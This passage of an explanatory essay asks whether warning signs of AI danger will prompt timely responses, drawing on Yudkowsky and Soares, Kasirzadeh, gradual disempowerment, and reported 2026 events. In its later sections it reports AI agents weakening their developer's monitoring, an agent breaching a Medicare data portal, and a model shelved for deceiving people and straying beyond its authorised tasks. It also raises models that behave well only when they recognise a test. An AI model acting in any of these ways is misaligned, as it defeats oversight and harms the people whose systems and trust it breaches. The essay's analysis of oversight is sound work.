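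MacAskill and Bensinger disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from those early forms. Bensinger expects researchers to patch each problem without understanding its cause, and expects the patches to fail on a system with many more options. In this view, going slower would help about as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that all the work people do along the way, with help from AI and perhaps with extra time, will fall short. Bensinger gives good reasons to doubt that lessons will carry over, but doesn't show that they can't. That doubt is already a serious problem for overseers, because a clean record with weak systems would not justify trusting a stronger one.

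### Signs that people see and dismiss

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* says that a useful warning has to come early enough for people to react, make a strong impression, and happen over a short time. If the harm arrives slowly, there may be no moment when people realize that something has changed.

Early alarms can also make later ones less effective. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page from the book's supplement, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the most easily alarmed person generally raises a concern first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. In their account, others rightly dismiss the concern, but society then learns to treat it as foolish, which makes it hard to raise again once the technology has improved.

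The supplement's *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes a disaster that happened even though people had recorded the warning. OceanGate, a company that took paying customers down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, fitted its submersible with sensors to measure strain on the carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds and that monitoring was not enough. OceanGate fired him. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company made several more deep dives, and 11 months after the bang the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

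Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in a similar position, with plenty of measurements but no theory for working out which ones indicate danger. The comparison is fair for some measurements. For example, OpenAI said the agents that weakened its monitoring might only have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The comparison is less fair for others, such as the cyber range results, which people can interpret without a theory of intelligence.

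### Harms that are acceptable one at a time

All these examples involve a single disaster that a warning could precede. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes such decisive risks from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption build up and make one another worse. They gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. Each harm may be well known and have its own regulator, but nobody may be responsible for assessing their combined effect.

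*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a way for people to lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does more of that work, the government has less reason to listen to its citizens. The same can happen in the economy as companies need fewer workers, and in culture as AI produces more of what people read and watch. Each change also makes it harder to resist the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

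Oversight can weaken without any single step looking like a mistake. Suppose a city lets AI handle parking appeals, then housing applications, then its budget, and each change saves money and reduces complaints. A council that compared each year only with the last would approve every step, much like a developer that lets risk rise by 5% with every release. Ten years later, the council might still have the legal right to overrule the system but no staff who could do the work without it.

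This argument is harder to test than a forecast of sudden takeover, because many of the early signs look like ordinary automation. It may also underestimate people's power to protect themselves while they still have it, by voting, owning shares in the companies that profit from AI, and passing laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that slow adoption gives institutions time to react to dangerous products, but it is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which could happen over decades in which every product worked as intended.

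### Whether people respond in time

Institutions can learn well from failure. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), also from the book's supplement, describes how NASA traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, changed the spacecraft and went on to land on the moon six times. The US aviation regulator investigates every air crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents happen less than once every 20 million flight hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. New rules followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

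In all three cases, people could investigate the failure and then try again. The Flash Crash is also a precedent for dealing with systems that act faster than people can. A circuit breaker can stop trading before anyone understands what went wrong, but somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger it.

COVID-19 is a less hopeful precedent. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the pandemic drew worldwide attention to the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mere possibility of a laboratory origin should have led governments to ban the riskiest work. They wrote that, as of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. A strong reaction can also be misdirected. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which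 was largely unrelated to the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people tend to use a shock to carry out plans they already have, so the plans need to exist beforehand.

Competition gives AI companies another reason to respond late. A company that pauses bears all the losses, and rivals may catch up, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it dropped its pledge to stop training at a threshold. MacAskill raises the same concern about badly designed government bans, which could stop the leading companies and leave more competitors when development resumed. If AI speeds up its own development, everyone will also have less time to decide.

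### What happened in 2026

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the world had barely reacted to early signs of AI misbehaviour. There was more to notice in 2026, and some reactions were much stronger.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. Most dated from May or June, and the company was still adding to the list in October. Publishing the cases was better than keeping them private, because other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own systems. But it did not end the problem, since four days later OpenAI described the agents that had weakened its monitoring.

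In one of the incidents, in June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning stricter rules. The incident was about as good a warning as anyone could hope for, since it did little harm and its lesson was obvious, but the people responsible for the portal learned of it two to four months late. At the latest reported pace, the time horizon of leading models grows by about 50% in two months and more than doubles in four.

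OpenAI responded much faster to a problem with one of its own models. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

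This is the best evidence from 2026 that warnings can work. OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it at a commercial cost, despite strong competition. However, OpenAI itself chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and a shelved model may still be in use inside the company. The model also misbehaved where OpenAI could see it, and the tests might miss one that behaved well because it recognised a test, as Apollo feared with GPT-6 Astra.

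The US government also acted quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that same month had called for voluntary government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

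A government can stop the use of a leading model within weeks, without waiting for a new law, but it is much less clear that it will do so for the right reasons. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, developers can't prepare for the next order, and outsiders can't judge whether the government is responding to danger.

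In these cases, the response was fastest when one organisation had both the information and the power to act. OpenAI could cancel its own release, and the Commerce Department could issue its own order. The Australian government had authority over its portal but did not know about the breach. Delays caused by missing information are easier to fix than most oversight problems. European law already requires organisations to report a personal data breach to a regulator within three days of discovering it. If AI developers had the same deadline for telling the victims of an agent's intrusion, models' time horizon would grow by only about 2% between the discovery and the report.
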